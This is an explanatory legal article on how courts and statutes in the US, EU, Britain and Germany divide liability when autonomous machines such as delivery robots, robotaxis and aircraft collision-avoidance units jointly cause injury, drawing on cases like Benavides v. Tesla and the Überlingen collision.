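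The US Supreme Court chose the second method for maritime law in *McDermott v. AmClyde* (1994), which arose from a crane accident at sea involving several suppliers' equipment. That method would probably apply to many injuries caused by uncrewed boats. It is fair to the company that goes to trial, but the victim must estimate the other company's share before seeing all the evidence.

Companies that work together, unlike Company A and Company B, can settle these questions in advance by contract. For instance, they can agree that the software vendor will cover any loss its software causes.

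### When nobody can say which machine did it

Victims normally have to prove that a particular defendant caused the harm. Two California cases from the 1940s moved part of that burden to the defendants.

In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters fired carelessly towards a third at the same time, and a pellet hit him in the eye. He couldn't prove whose gun it came from. The court required each of the two shooters to prove that he had not fired that shot. Neither could, so both were liable for the whole injury.

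Shifting the burden of proof would help a pedestrian who was knocked over in the dark by one of two companies' speeding delivery robots and couldn't tell which. It does little for the cyclist, because everyone knows which machine hit the cyclist and what each one did. The dispute is about whether either company was careless. *Summers* shifts the burden only after the victim proves that both defendants were careless, and the cyclist would need the missing logs to prove that.

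*Ybarra v. Spangard* (1944) goes further. A patient woke from an appendix operation with a shoulder injury and could not tell who had caused it. The court allowed him to call on all the doctors and nurses who had been in charge of him to explain the injury. At the retrial, those who testified said they had seen nothing that could have injured him. The judge held them liable anyway, and an appeals court agreed.

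The cyclist is in a similar position, since the companies have nearly all the information. But the defendants in *Ybarra* were all caring for the same unconscious patient, and courts have been reluctant to extend the case to defendants who are strangers to one another, like Company A and Company B, whose machines happened to meet at a crossing. The case fits a warehouse better, where an operator, a controller vendor and three vehicle vendors have agreed to work on the same floor.

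Extending *Ybarra* to such encounters would give companies a strong reason to keep their records. It could also make a blameless company pay because another company's data was missing. A narrower rule would avoid most of that unfairness by shifting the burden only to a company that had failed to keep records it should have kept.

### Makers of sound components

A company that supplies a component for someone else's machine has a limited duty. Under the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998), an influential summary of US law, the supplier is liable if the component itself is defective. It is also liable if it substantially participated in integrating the component into the machine's design, the integration made the machine defective, and that defect caused the harm.

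A camera maker can't check every machine that contains its cameras, so if a robot company mounts a good camera where mud covers it, the robot company should be liable for any harm that results.

The rule probably protects a vendor of driving software less, because the vendor usually has to adapt its software to the vehicle's brakes, steering and sensors. That is hard to do without taking a substantial part in the integration. In the June 2025 towing accident, for example, L3Harris's software and BlackSea's boat apparently both worked as designed, so a claimant would want to know who decided how a dockside operator's message could start autonomous operation.

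Volvo would have had a stronger case for protection after the 2018 Tempe crash. Under this rule, supplying a sound car would not have been enough to make Volvo liable. A claimant would have had to show that Volvo also helped design the arrangement that switched off the car's emergency braking.

In maritime cases, a maker may also have to warn about a part it didn't make. *Air and Liquid Systems v. DeVries* (2019) concerned makers of ship equipment that needed asbestos parts to work. The US Supreme Court held that a maker must warn if its product requires another part, it has reason to know that the combination is likely to be dangerous, and it has no reason to believe users will realise the danger. A boatbuilder whose hull needs another company's autonomy software could fall under that rule.

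Company A can't rely on this doctrine to argue that its robot was sound and only the combination was dangerous, because the robot is not a component of Company B's robotaxi. Company A would have to argue instead that it couldn't reasonably have foreseen the swerve.

### Benavides v. Tesla: a driver and an automated system

The best-known recent US verdict of this kind divided responsibility between a driver and a carmaker. On 25 April 2019, George McGee drove a Tesla Model S through an intersection in Key Largo, Florida, at about 62 mph while reaching for a dropped phone, according to Insurance Journal (2026). The car had Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, which steers and controls speed but requires the driver to supervise. The car hit a parked SUV and the couple standing beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and badly injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

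The victims' lawyers argued that the car was defective because it did not block Autopilot on roads it wasn't suited to, use a camera to check that the driver was watching, or brake automatically for hazards outside its lane. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami assigned 33% of the responsibility to Tesla and 67% to the driver, McGee, who had already settled with the victims.

| | Benavides's side | Angulo | Total |
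|---|---|---|---|
| **Full compensatory loss** | $59 million | $70 million | $129 million |
| **Tesla's 33%** | $19.5 million | $23.1 million | $42.6 million |
| **Punitive damages against Tesla** | | | $200 million |

Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) reports that Tesla's share of the compensatory damages plus the punitive damages comes to about $243 million. Because Florida uses several liability, the victims can't collect McGee's $86.4 million share from Tesla. Few drivers could pay that much, so most of the compensatory loss probably falls on the victims, much as the missing $700,000 falls on the cyclist. The punitive damages more than cover that loss here, but they are meant to punish Tesla, and a victim can't count on receiving any.

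Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v Tesla Inc* (2026) page listed the appeal as pending in August 2026.

In its brief supporting Tesla, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce argues that the three features were not standard in 2019, that braking for hazards outside the lane could have made cars stop unnecessarily and caused rear-end crashes, and that McGee had overridden the system by pressing the accelerator. The Chamber represents businesses and is plainly partisan here, but its concern about false alarms is real. Uber gave the same reason for delaying its test car's braking in Tempe. That concern is a less persuasive argument against a driver-monitoring camera, which wouldn't need to apply the brakes.

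The punitive damages may be more vulnerable than Tesla's 33% share of the liability. The Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that Tesla's conduct was not reprehensible enough to justify them, and stresses that the jury held the driver mainly responsible. Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the court to throw out the judgment or at least cut the punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. Three times Tesla's share of the compensatory damages is about $128 million. Three times the full compensatory damages would be $387 million, which is more than the jury awarded, so the states' request makes sense only if the limit is based on Tesla's share.

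The verdict is good evidence that a jury will hold a company partly responsible for an automated feature even when a driver has behaved very badly. It is weak evidence of how a jury would divide fault between two vendors, because Autopilot was a driver-assistance system and McGee was supposed to be driving. In the running example, nobody has McGee's role, and the jury would have to compare two pieces of software.

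### Überlingen: two aircraft, two units and a controller

The Überlingen disaster shows that courts can reach many different conclusions about one accident. On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev passenger jet and a Boeing 757 cargo jet collided over southern Germany, killing all 71 people on board. The Tupolev, flown by Bashkirian Airlines, was taking a group of mostly Russian schoolchildren from Moscow to Barcelona. It carried 60 passengers and nine crew, and the Boeing, flown for DHL, carried two pilots, according to the FAA's *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200*.

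Both aircraft carried the same model of traffic alert and collision avoidance system (TCAS), the TCAS 2000. A TCAS detects nearby aircraft and tells the crew to climb or descend, and two units coordinate by radio so that they don't send both aircraft the same way. According to Aviation Communications and Surveillance Systems (ACSS), a US manufacturer, Honeywell designed and first made the TCAS 2000, and ACSS later took over production. It is unclear which company built the unit in each aircraft.

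The collision took less than a minute to develop. The German accident investigation bureau, BFU, reconstructed it from the flight recorders, the units' stored data, radio recordings and radar. The main events, in universal time, were:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 21:34:42 | The Boeing's unit warns its crew of nearby traffic |
| 21:34:49 | An air traffic controller in Zurich tells the Tupolev's crew to descend |
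| 21:34:56 | The units tell the Boeing's crew to descend and the Tupolev's crew to climb |
| 21:35:10 | The Boeing's unit tells its crew to descend faster |
| 21:35:19 | The Boeing's crew tells the controller that it is descending on the unit's instruction |
| 21:35:24 | The Tupolev's unit tells its crew to climb faster |
| 21:35:32 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet |

The Tupolev's crew kept following the controller's instructions, so both aircraft descended at the same time. The controller worked for Skyguide, the Swiss air traffic company, and was covering two workstations alone while a colleague rested. Maintenance work had taken the main radar system and the telephones out of normal use. The controller didn't know what TCAS instructions either crew had received until the Boeing's crew reported its descent, only 13 seconds before the impact.

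**The safety investigation.** BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004) named two immediate causes: the controller noticed the danger too late, and the Tupolev's crew descended against the instruction of its collision-avoidance system (TCAS). It also faulted Skyguide's management for tolerating one-person night shifts for years, and the rules and instructions on TCAS, including the manufacturer's, for being incomplete and partly contradictory. BFU assigned no percentages of fault, because German law limits its investigations to preventing future accidents. FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism* described Skyguide as the most widely criticised party.

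Bashkirian Airlines sued Germany for €2.6 million. In 2006, a court in Konstanz held Germany responsible because it had never validly transferred the task of securing its airspace to Switzerland, as DW's *Germany Found Responsible for 2002 Mid-Air Collision* (2006) reported. Germany was therefore liable for Skyguide's mistakes. Germany appealed, but the two sides settled in 2013 before the higher court ruled on the legal questions.

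In similar claims, DHL and 19 insurers sought €36 million from Germany, and Skyguide's insurer sought €2.5 million from Bashkirian Airlines. The airline later filed for bankruptcy, so the insurer faced the same difficulty that Company A would face in claiming contribution from Company B.

In 2007, a Swiss criminal court in Bülach convicted four of eight Skyguide employees of negligent manslaughter over the Überlingen collision and acquitted the others. Three managers received suspended one-year prison sentences. The judge said that leaving one controller in charge at night went against the principles of air traffic safety, according to DW's *Air Traffic Execs Guilty* (2007). DW reported that the fourth convicted employee was fined 13,500 francs and sentenced to 90 days in jail. But *The Überlingen Case* (Starrantino and Finocchiaro, 2012), a presentation by two staff at the European air traffic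 organisation EUROCONTROL, describes the sentence as a suspended financial penalty. This is probably right, since Swiss courts set such penalties in daily units, and 90 units of 150 francs make 13,500. Nobody appealed. The controller could not stand trial because a man whose wife and two children died in the collision had killed him in 2004.

**Barcelona, 2010 and 2012.** Relatives of 30 passengers sued Honeywell and ACSS, the makers of the collision-avoidance system, first in the US and then in Spain. In the US, Honeywell said that both units had worked as approved and that the crews would have avoided the collision by obeying them, according to AVweb. A federal judge in New Jersey decided that Spain was a more suitable place for the case. An international convention then required the Spanish courts to apply the law of each company's home state, which was New Jersey for Honeywell and Arizona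 for ACSS.

The Barcelona trial court found in 2010 that the pilots' manual was defective because it did not state clearly that a TCAS instruction overrides a controller's, but it found no proven defect in the design or manufacture. It treated the manual as one of several causes and assigned ACSS 20% of the responsibility under Arizona law. It did not reduce Honeywell's liability in the same way, because it read New Jersey law as not allowing it to assign shares to parties that nobody had sued. The awards totaled about $10.5 million.

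The appeal court ruled much more harshly in 2012. It found defects in the design, manufacture and instructions, held that these alone had caused the collision, and split the damages equally between the two companies. Starrantino and Finocchiaro put the new total at $66.5 million. Some families had settled with Honeywell by then, and the court ordered ACSS to pay them only its half.

Honeywell and ACSS appealed again and partly succeeded. In *Sentencia 649/2014, de 13 de enero de 2015*, Spain's Supreme Court cleared them of liability for the design because they could only build what the aviation authorities had approved. It also found that Skyguide's failures were serious enough for it to bear a substantial part of the responsibility. That finding halved what ACSS owed under Arizona's several liability, but New Jersey's rule gave Honeywell no such reduction.

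The effect on one family's awards shows how much the courts disagreed:

| | Honeywell (New Jersey law) | ACSS (Arizona law) |
|---|---|---|
| **2010** | $96,799 | $215,801 |
| **2012** | $1,500,000 | $1,500,000 |
| **2015** | $1,500,000 | $750,000 |

In 2010 ACSS owed this family more than Honeywell did, even though ACSS's share was 20%, because the trial court made only ACSS pay for non-financial losses. By 2015 ACSS owed half as much as Honeywell. The accident and the product were the same, so both differences came from the companies having different home states.

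The companies had also argued that failing to prevent an accident makes a safety device ineffective but not dangerous. The Tribunal Supremo rejected this. If a device is meant to prevent a particular harm and a defect stops it from doing so, the maker can be liable for that harm even though someone else created the danger. A company selling collision-avoidance software for robots or boats could expect the same argument to fail.

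The dispute over manufacturing was about how to interpret a data log, which repeated the same altitude for four seconds at a time. The families said the unit should have reversed its instruction once both aircraft were descending, but didn't because it was slow to process altitude readings. ACSS replied that the unit updated its calculations every second but stored altitude in steps of 128 feet, and that an aircraft descending at 1,200 feet a minute takes about six seconds to drop that far. The judges noted that the descent had sometimes been much faster. At 2,600 feet a minute, which the Boeing reached, the drop takes only three seconds.

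ACSS pointed to the source code as proof, but the code filled several volumes, and the court said it obviously couldn't find the alleged error by reading them. The court declined to reassess the evidence, which was not its role. Judges would depend even more on experts in a case involving a robotaxi's neural network.

Each decision makes some sense given who was in court. The Swiss prosecutors charged air traffic staff, the airline sued Germany, and the families in Barcelona sued the manufacturers. No court had all these parties before it and divided the full responsibility among them. A cyclist who sued Company A in one state and Company B in another could get similarly inconsistent results.

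The Überlingen collision is a limited precedent for joint harm by autonomous machines. The two TCAS units were the same model and gave compatible instructions. Their instructions conflicted with those of a human controller, and human crews chose which to obey.

### Air France 447: a maker and an operator both guilty

Criminal courts can hold two companies fully responsible for the same deaths without dividing responsibility between them. On 21 May 2026, the Paris Court of Appeal convicted both Airbus and Air France of corporate manslaughter over the loss of Air France flight 447 (DW, *French court finds Airbus, Air France guilty in 2009 crash*, 2026). The Airbus A330 crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had probably blocked its airspeed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the crew failed to recover from the stall that followed.

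A lower court had acquitted both companies in 2023. The appeal court found them "solely and entirely responsible" and fined each €225,000, the maximum. Both said they would appeal.

These are criminal fines, so they punish the aircraft's maker and operator but do not compensate the families. They total less than €2,000 for each person who died. The court also didn't have to decide which company was more to blame or what would happen if one couldn't pay, but a civil court dealing with the cyclist's $1,000,000 would have to decide both.

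## European and British statutes on shared liability

The European Parliament and Council of the European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) requires a company whose defective product injures someone to pay compensation, even if the company took every reasonable precaution. The cyclist would therefore not have to show that anyone at Company A or Company B was careless, but would have no claim under the Directive if neither machine was defective. German and British law partly fill that gap by making a vehicle's keeper or insurer pay first, whether or not the vehicle was defective.

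### Which products and companies the Directive covers

Directive 2024/2853 replaces a directive from 1985. It applies to products first sold or first put to commercial use in the EU after 8 December 2026, while machines already in service stay under the old rules. But if a software update makes a machine more dangerous and changes its performance in a way the original risk assessment didn't foresee, the machine generally counts as a new product from then on. A monthly bug fix probably wouldn't qualify, but an update that let pavement robots cross main roads for the first time might.

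Software is a product in its own right, whether it runs on the machine or in the cloud, and its developer counts as a manufacturer.

Company A could try to avoid strict liability in the US by arguing that it has never sold a robot. That argument fails under the Directive, which defines manufacturers to include companies that make products for their own use. But a company that only runs machines is not liable under the Directive. If Company A had bought its robots, the cyclist would have to claim against the vendor, unless Company A had presented itself as the manufacturer by putting its name on them.

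When one machine combines parts from several vendors, the victim can claim against more than one of them. If the robotaxi's driving software came from a separate vendor and was defective, the cyclist could claim the full $1,000,000 from that vendor or from the company that built the software into the car. The vendor could defend itself by proving that the car's design or the carmaker's instructions had caused the defect.

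A manufacturer can agree by contract not to reclaim money from a small firm whose software is defective. The victim can still claim from either company. According to Inside Privacy, a blog by the law firm Covington, the German and Slovak drafts left this provision out, and the German government considered it unnecessary because contract law already allows such agreements.

If a warehouse robot in a mixed fleet can't work without instructions from a fleet controller, the Directive can classify the controller as a component of the robot. But the robot's maker is liable for a defective controller only if it supplied the controller or agreed to the connection. Making the robot technically able to connect, for example by following VDA 5050, does not count as agreement. The controller's vendor is liable for the defect in either case.

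### Proving that a machine was defective

A product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that the public at large is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts consider how people can foreseeably use the product and whether it can learn new behaviour. For a safety device, they also consider any failure to prevent the harm it is meant to prevent. Spain's Supreme Court applied much the same principle to the makers of the collision-avoidance units involved in the Überlingen mid-air collision.

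The cyclist could argue that a robot shouldn't reverse into a traffic lane without checking it, and that a robotaxi shouldn't leave its lane to save a robot if that endangers a person. The counterfactual replays would support both arguments. A replay with improved software is less useful, because the existence of a better version doesn't by itself make the old one defective.

To get the logs, the cyclist has to sue and present enough evidence to make the claim plausible. The court must then order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, within limits that protect trade secrets. It can also require the defendant to present the evidence in an understandable form, which should help with a robotaxi log in which the robot appears only as "object 31".

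This right covers only the defendant's evidence. If the cyclist sues only Company B, the Directive doesn't help the cyclist get Company A's logs, because it leaves disclosure by third parties to national law. It also leaves disclosure before a lawsuit to national law, and Company A's robot may have overwritten its data by the time the cyclist sues. Suing both companies early is therefore probably safest.

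A court must presume that a product was defective in any of these situations:

- The company doesn't disclose evidence that the court ordered it to disclose.
- The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm.
- An obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the harm.

The second presumption also covers a machine that lacks a recorder required by law. After a joint accident, a missing recorder could therefore help the victim rather than hinder them. But this applies only where a law requires a recorder, and a delivery robot with fixed software may not need one even under the EU's new Machinery Regulation. If Company A's robot lawfully overwrote its data before anyone asked for it, the company may have nothing left to disclose and no presumption to rebut.

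Courts must also presume a defect, or its causal link to the harm, if the victim faces excessive difficulty in proving it but shows that it is likely. The cyclist would not have to explain how a neural network works. The company can rebut this presumption, as it can the others.

This rule is hard to apply when two machines are involved, because the cyclist has to show that a particular product was likely to be defective. Suppose that, on the surviving evidence, there is a 45% chance that only the robot was defective, a 45% chance that only the robotaxi was, and a 10% chance that neither was. The chance that a defective product injured the cyclist is then 90%. But if "likely" means more than 50%, the cyclist can't use the presumption against either company.

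The Directive doesn't define "likely", which may turn out to mean something less. Countries already differ on how difficult proof has to be before the presumption applies. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reports that Finland and Sweden proposed wording that may make the presumption easier to use. In *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive*, Jones Day, another law firm, reports that Sweden regards the presumptions as in effect reversing the burden of proof. Both firms advise companies, so they have some reason to stress the risks, but the wording leaves courts a lot of room for interpretation.

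Even after a court finds a defect, a company can defend itself by proving that scientific and technical knowledge at the time was not advanced enough for anyone to discover it. Company B might argue that it couldn't have discovered how its software would respond to a rival's secret software. That argument is weak here, since the press covered the similar West Hollywood collision in 2024. The argument would be stronger if the accident depended on an obscure flaw in an update that Company A had released the day before. Countries can exclude this defence, and Finland planned to.

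### Who pays when one, both or neither is defective

If defects in both companies' machines cause the harm, Article 12 of the EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive makes the manufacturers jointly and severally liable. If only one machine is defective, Article 13 does not allow its manufacturer's liability to be reduced on the ground that a third party's act also contributed to the harm.

| | Robotaxi defective | Robotaxi not defective |
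|---|---|---|
| **Robot defective** | Cyclist can collect $1,000,000 from either company | Company A owes $1,000,000 |
| **Robot not defective** | Company B owes $1,000,000 | Neither company owes anything under the Directive |

Under the Directive, if both machines were defective and Company B had no money, Company A would owe the cyclist the full $1,000,000, instead of the $300,000 it would owe under several liability in Arizona or Florida. The amount could still vary between countries, because the Directive leaves compensation for pain and suffering to national law. If pain and suffering make up $400,000 of the loss, as assumed earlier, only the other $600,000 is secure in all of them.

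A company that has paid compensation can claim against others that are liable under the Directive, but Article 14 leaves the details to national law and doesn't set each company's share. If Company A pays because only its robot was defective, Article 14 gives it no claim against Company B, so it would need another legal ground, such as Company B's negligence.

The bottom-right cell of the table shows the Directive's main weakness in cases of joint harm. Suppose the robot backed off the kerb to avoid a child, and the robotaxi was travelling at a speed that any careful designer would have chosen. Each machine might be as safe as the public is entitled to expect, and the cyclist would still be hurt. Article 12 doesn't help, because it only makes companies share liability they already have, even when the harm comes from combining two non-defective products.

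A court could avoid this result by finding that the public is entitled to expect autonomous machines not to injure a lawful cyclist when the machines meet each other. The injury would then be evidence of a defect. This has some appeal, since the cyclist couldn't have prevented the conflict between the two designs. But the Directive makes companies liable for defective products, not for every injury that a product helps to cause. The court would still have to decide which product was defective, and it shouldn't find that both were just because it can't tell which one was.

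### Whether strangers' machines are "used together"

Article 7(2)(d) might narrow the gap. It requires courts deciding whether a product is defective to consider how other products that "can be expected to be used together with the product" could foreseeably affect it. Lawyers could read this requirement in two ways.

On the narrow reading, someone has to be using the products as a combination. The Directive's example is a smart home, where one owner connects several devices. A fleet controller and its robots would qualify, and so would trucks in a platoon or a boat and its autonomy software. Company A's robot and Company B's robotaxi would not, because they only happened to be on the same street and had different users, different jobs and no connection.

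The broad reading relies on the wording that follows, which covers products used together "including by means of inter-connection". If connection is only one way of using products together, sharing a street could be another. The Directive's introductory notes also refer more generally to the foreseeable effects of other products, without requiring that the products be used together. In a city like Los Angeles, both companies expect their machines to encounter each other.

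The narrow reading seems closer to the ordinary meaning of "used together". Few people would say that a bicycle and a passing bus are used together, even if they often share a road. No court has decided the question yet, because the new rules don't cover products that were on the market before 9 December 2026.

The list in Article 7 isn't complete, and courts must consider all the circumstances, including foreseeable use. Driving a robotaxi in a city with delivery robots is plainly a foreseeable use, so Company B can't defend a car that copes badly with delivery robots by pointing out that the company has no connection with the robots' makers.

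Even the broad reading would help mainly against Company B. Article 7(2)(d) concerns the effect of other products on the product the court is assessing. The robot affected the robotaxi by making it swerve, but the robotaxi may have had no effect on the robot, which reversed for unrelated reasons. The cyclist would have to rely on the robot's foreseeable use near traffic to show that it was defective. Neither reading removes the gap, because a court that takes full account of both machines can still find that each was safe enough.

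### Damage to property used only for work

Suppose the robotaxi had braked in its lane, as in one of the replays, and wrecked the robot without hurting anyone. Company A couldn't claim for the robot under the Directive, even if the robotaxi was defective. Only individuals can claim under it, and it excludes property used exclusively for professional purposes.

Most damage that autonomous machines do to each other therefore falls under other law. This includes the damage Waymo reported after the West Hollywood collision, and damage when one company's warehouse vehicle rams another's. Companies that work together can deal with such damage by contract, but those whose machines meet by chance have to rely on negligence law or the vehicle rules described below.

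The exclusion can also affect an injured person. If the cyclist was a courier who used the bicycle only for deliveries, the Directive would cover the injuries and the resulting lost earnings, but not damage to the bicycle. It would cover that damage if the cyclist also rode the bicycle at weekends.

### Adoption by member states

Each of the EU's 27 countries has to write this directive into national law by 9 December 2026. By Reed Smith's count from about August, only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Another 12 had draft laws, seven had taken first steps, and five (Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain) had made no known public progress.

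The German Bundestag passed its law in the second week of October, according to the press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). Other countries have probably made progress since August too, but it is unlikely that all of them met the deadline.

A person generally can't enforce a directive directly against a private company, so until Spain implements the Directive, the cyclist's claim there might still depend on the old rules. Spanish courts would have to interpret existing law in line with the Directive as far as they could. If that wasn't enough, the cyclist might be able to claim compensation from the Spanish state for missing the deadline, but that would require another lawsuit.

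In 2022 the European Commission also proposed a companion law, the AI Liability Directive, for cases that depend on fault. It would have let courts order disclosure about high-risk AI systems. If a victim proved that a company had been at fault, courts could also have presumed, under certain conditions, that the fault had caused the AI system's behaviour. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and formally did so later that year.

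The withdrawal of the AI Liability Directive matters most for companies that run machines they didn't make. If a delivery company had skipped the maintenance on a sound robot, the cyclist would have to prove fault under national law, without the help the directive proposed. But the directive wouldn't have filled the main gap, because it required someone to be at fault. It wouldn't have helped the cyclist if both machines were sound and both companies careful.

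### British insurer liability

In Britain, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 requires the insurer of an automated vehicle to compensate the victim if the vehicle causes an accident while driving itself. The victim doesn't have to prove that the vehicle was defective or that anyone was careless.

The Act also covers an accident that an automated vehicle only partly caused, which makes it well suited to joint harm. In the running example:

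1. The cyclist claims the full loss from Company B's insurer, because the robotaxi was at least part of the cause.
2. The insurer pays. It can reduce the payment only if the cyclist was partly at fault.
3. The insurer claims against anyone else who was liable to the cyclist, such as Company A or the vendor of a defective part.

Companies that can afford experts argue over logs, clocks and predictions, mostly in the last step. The cyclist still has to show that the robotaxi was a cause, which is easy if the robotaxi hit the cyclist but could be harder if it braked for no reason and made another vehicle swerve.

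The Act has no formula for dividing the loss between two machines. In England and Wales, judges would probably use the general law of contribution and set whatever shares they considered just. Company A would have to pay a share only if it was itself liable, through negligence or a defective product. If Company A was not negligent and its robot was not defective, Company B's insurer would bear the whole $1,000,000.

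The insurer must also pay for damage to other people's property, but not for damage to the insured vehicle. Company A could therefore claim for a wrecked robot, which the EU's Directive would not allow.

The 2018 Act's insurer rules took effect in 2021, but they apply only to vehicles that the government has listed as able to drive themselves safely, and it does not appear to have listed any. The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* replaces the list with a system of authorisation. It also makes a company answerable to regulators for how each authorised vehicle drives, but victims would still claim against the insurer under the 2018 Act. CMS expects the 2024 Act to be fully in force in the second half of 2027. Until it is, someone hit by a robotaxi being tested in London would probably have to prove negligence or a defect, though the vehicle would still need insurance.

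The EU's new Directive does not apply in Great Britain, which still uses a 1987 law based on the previous Directive. It is unclear whether that law covers software supplied on its own. Northern Ireland, however, must implement the new Directive by 9 December 2026, according to CMS's *Transposition Time*.

### German keeper liability

Germany has long made the keeper of a motor vehicle pay for injuries that result from its operation, without proof of fault. The keeper is whoever uses the vehicle for their own account and controls that use, so the keeper of a robotaxi is usually its operator, even if another company owns it. The Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Haftung bei Unfällen mit Elektrokleinstfahrzeugen im Straßenverkehr* (2026), a German government bill on e-scooter accidents, explains that the victim can also claim directly from the keeper's insurer.

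The keeper avoids liability only if force majeure caused the accident, meaning an extraordinary event from outside traffic, such as a landslide. A robot backing off a kerb wouldn't count. For autonomous driving, the law caps this liability at €10 million for all deaths and injuries in one accident, which is far more than the cyclist needs.

In German courts, a vehicle's keeper can be liable even if the vehicle touched no one, provided the way it moved contributed to the accident, for instance by making another driver swerve. If keeper liability covers delivery robots, Company A, like Company B, would therefore be liable to the cyclist, who could collect the full amount from either keeper.

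The keepers then divide the loss under section 17 of the Road Traffic Act according to the circumstances, above all how far each vehicle caused the harm. Courts consider both proven mistakes and the danger each vehicle brings to traffic. A car is much heavier and faster than a pavement robot, so Company B might bear the larger share even if nobody could prove that either machine had made a mistake. A Shapley calculation would instead split the loss evenly.

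If a court set the shares at 70% for Company B and 30% for Company A, Company B's insurer would pay the cyclist $1,000,000 and recover $300,000. Company B could avoid its share entirely by proving that even the greatest possible care would not have prevented the accident. That would be difficult, because approaching more slowly or braking in its lane would have prevented the cyclist's injuries. The defence also isn't available if a fault in the vehicle caused the accident, and a software error would probably count as a fault.

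Section 17 also covers damage to the keepers' own vehicles. German law therefore has a rule for the collisions between machines that the EU's Directive excludes, as long as both count as vehicles under keeper liability.

A keeper's insurer that has paid the victim can also claim under the Directive, which allows claims by those who take over a victim's rights. If the robotaxi's driving software was defective, Company B's insurer could claim against the software vendor with the same disclosure rights and presumptions the cyclist would have had.

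### Whether delivery robots count

The Directive covers delivery robots because they are products. German and British vehicle law is much less clear.

German keeper liability exempts vehicles that can't go faster than 20 km/h, except those with an autonomous driving function while they are operating autonomously. In an earlier trial in Hamburg, described by Germany's economics ministry (BMWi), the authorities classified a delivery robot that travelled at no more than 6 km/h as a motor vehicle. At that speed, Company A would be exempt unless the exception for autonomous operation applied. If Company A were exempt, the cyclist would have to prove that it was at fault.

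Starship, which makes delivery robots, argues that its robots belong in that autonomous category. In a memo prepared for talks with the transport ministry, *Entwurf eines Memos für eine Verordnung zum skalierten Betrieb von Lieferrobotern*, the company points out that the legal definition depends on what a vehicle can do and isn't limited to cars or to the roadway. If Starship is right, its robots' keepers would be strictly liable, but the ministry could approve the robots nationwide without a new act of parliament.

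Starship concedes that no high court appears to have ruled on the question, and there are good reasons for doubt. The definition also requires particular technical equipment, and the rules allow operation only in an approved area. In a separate paper, Starship says that German law has no separate category for delivery robots and that its current pilot projects operate under special exemptions. A robot might also lose its autonomous status while a remote worker steers it. Merely watching it probably wouldn't change its status, since German law requires humans to supervise autonomous vehicles anyway.

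In the example above, if keeper liability covers the robot, Company B's insurer recovers $300,000 from Company A. If it doesn't, and nobody can prove that the robot was defective or that Company A was careless, the insurer recovers nothing. The cyclist receives $1,000,000 either way, because the robotaxi's keeper is liable.

Germany's 20 km/h exemption from keeper liability would matter much more to the victim if no car was involved. Suppose robots from two delivery companies block each other on a pavement, one backs away, and a pedestrian trips over it. If the exemption applies to both robots, the pedestrian has to prove a defect or fault. According to a summary by the Bundestag, its research service wrote in 2026 that keeper liability for automated driving protects accident victims without gaps. That is broadly true of robotaxis, but not yet of delivery robots.

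Germany has just dealt with a similar problem for e-scooters, which the 20 km/h exemption also covered. The government's bill removes the exemption for them, and the Bundestag voted on it in July 2026, according to the SPD-Bundestagsfraktion's *Neue Haftungsregeln für E-Scooter*. Victims often could not prove who had ridden or parked a scooter badly. Rented scooters made up about 20% of those in use but caused about 40% of the damage to third parties. The government reasoned that fleet companies profit from the scooters and should bear the cost of accidents, which would also discourage them from adding scooters where the extra risk outweighs the benefit.

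The same reasoning applies to delivery robots, perhaps more strongly, since a robot has no rider to sue. However, the bill covers only a defined class of small electric vehicles meant for riders. It keeps the exemption for motorised wheelchairs, and for slow farm and construction vehicles because their accident numbers haven't risen. The government didn't include delivery robots among the kinds of vehicle it considered important in practice, probably because there are still so few in Germany.

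In Britain, an insurer would be liable for harm caused by a delivery robot only if the robot counted as a motor vehicle, the government had authorised it, and it was driving itself. It might well count as a motor vehicle, because the legal definition of a road includes the pavement beside it. Under the 2018 Act, a vehicle is driving itself when nobody is controlling it and nobody needs to monitor it. A robot that relies on a remote supervisor to watch every crossing, as Serve described in West Hollywood, might fail that test at crossings, where it is most dangerous.

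Making the robotaxi's insurer pay first is good for the cyclist, but it can leave too much of the cost with car insurers. An insurer that pays out $1,000,000 has a strong incentive to recover 30% from Company A. If the cyclist's loss was only $20,000, that share would be $6,000, which wouldn't pay for experts to align the clocks and replay the accident. Insurers could agree on standard shares for small claims, but Company A has little reason to join while the rules don't cover its robots.

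## Proposals for liability between autonomous machines

Under German keeper liability, the cyclist collects compensation first and the two companies divide the cost afterwards, which can be slow and expensive. Economists and legal scholars have proposed several alternatives. Some would give companies better reasons to prevent accidents, and others would avoid the expense of working out which machine was at fault. Several focus on cars, and some of those work badly when one machine is a pavement robot and the victim is a bystander.

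### Damages paid to the state

In *On the Redesign of Accident Liability for the World of Autonomous Vehicles* (2019), the Harvard law professor Steven Shavell argues that when two autonomous vehicles collide, making each owner pay for the other's loss can leave both with no more reason to avoid accidents than if nobody were liable.

Suppose a collision costs each owner 100, so the total loss is 200. Without liability, each owner bears a loss of 100. Under strict liability, each owner also pays the other 100 and receives 100, and so still ends up 100 worse off. Shavell would keep strict liability but send both payments to the state:

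| | Own loss | Pays | Receives | Total cost to each owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **No liability** | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| **Strict liability to the other owner** | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| **Strict liability to the state** | 100 | 100 | 0 | 200 |

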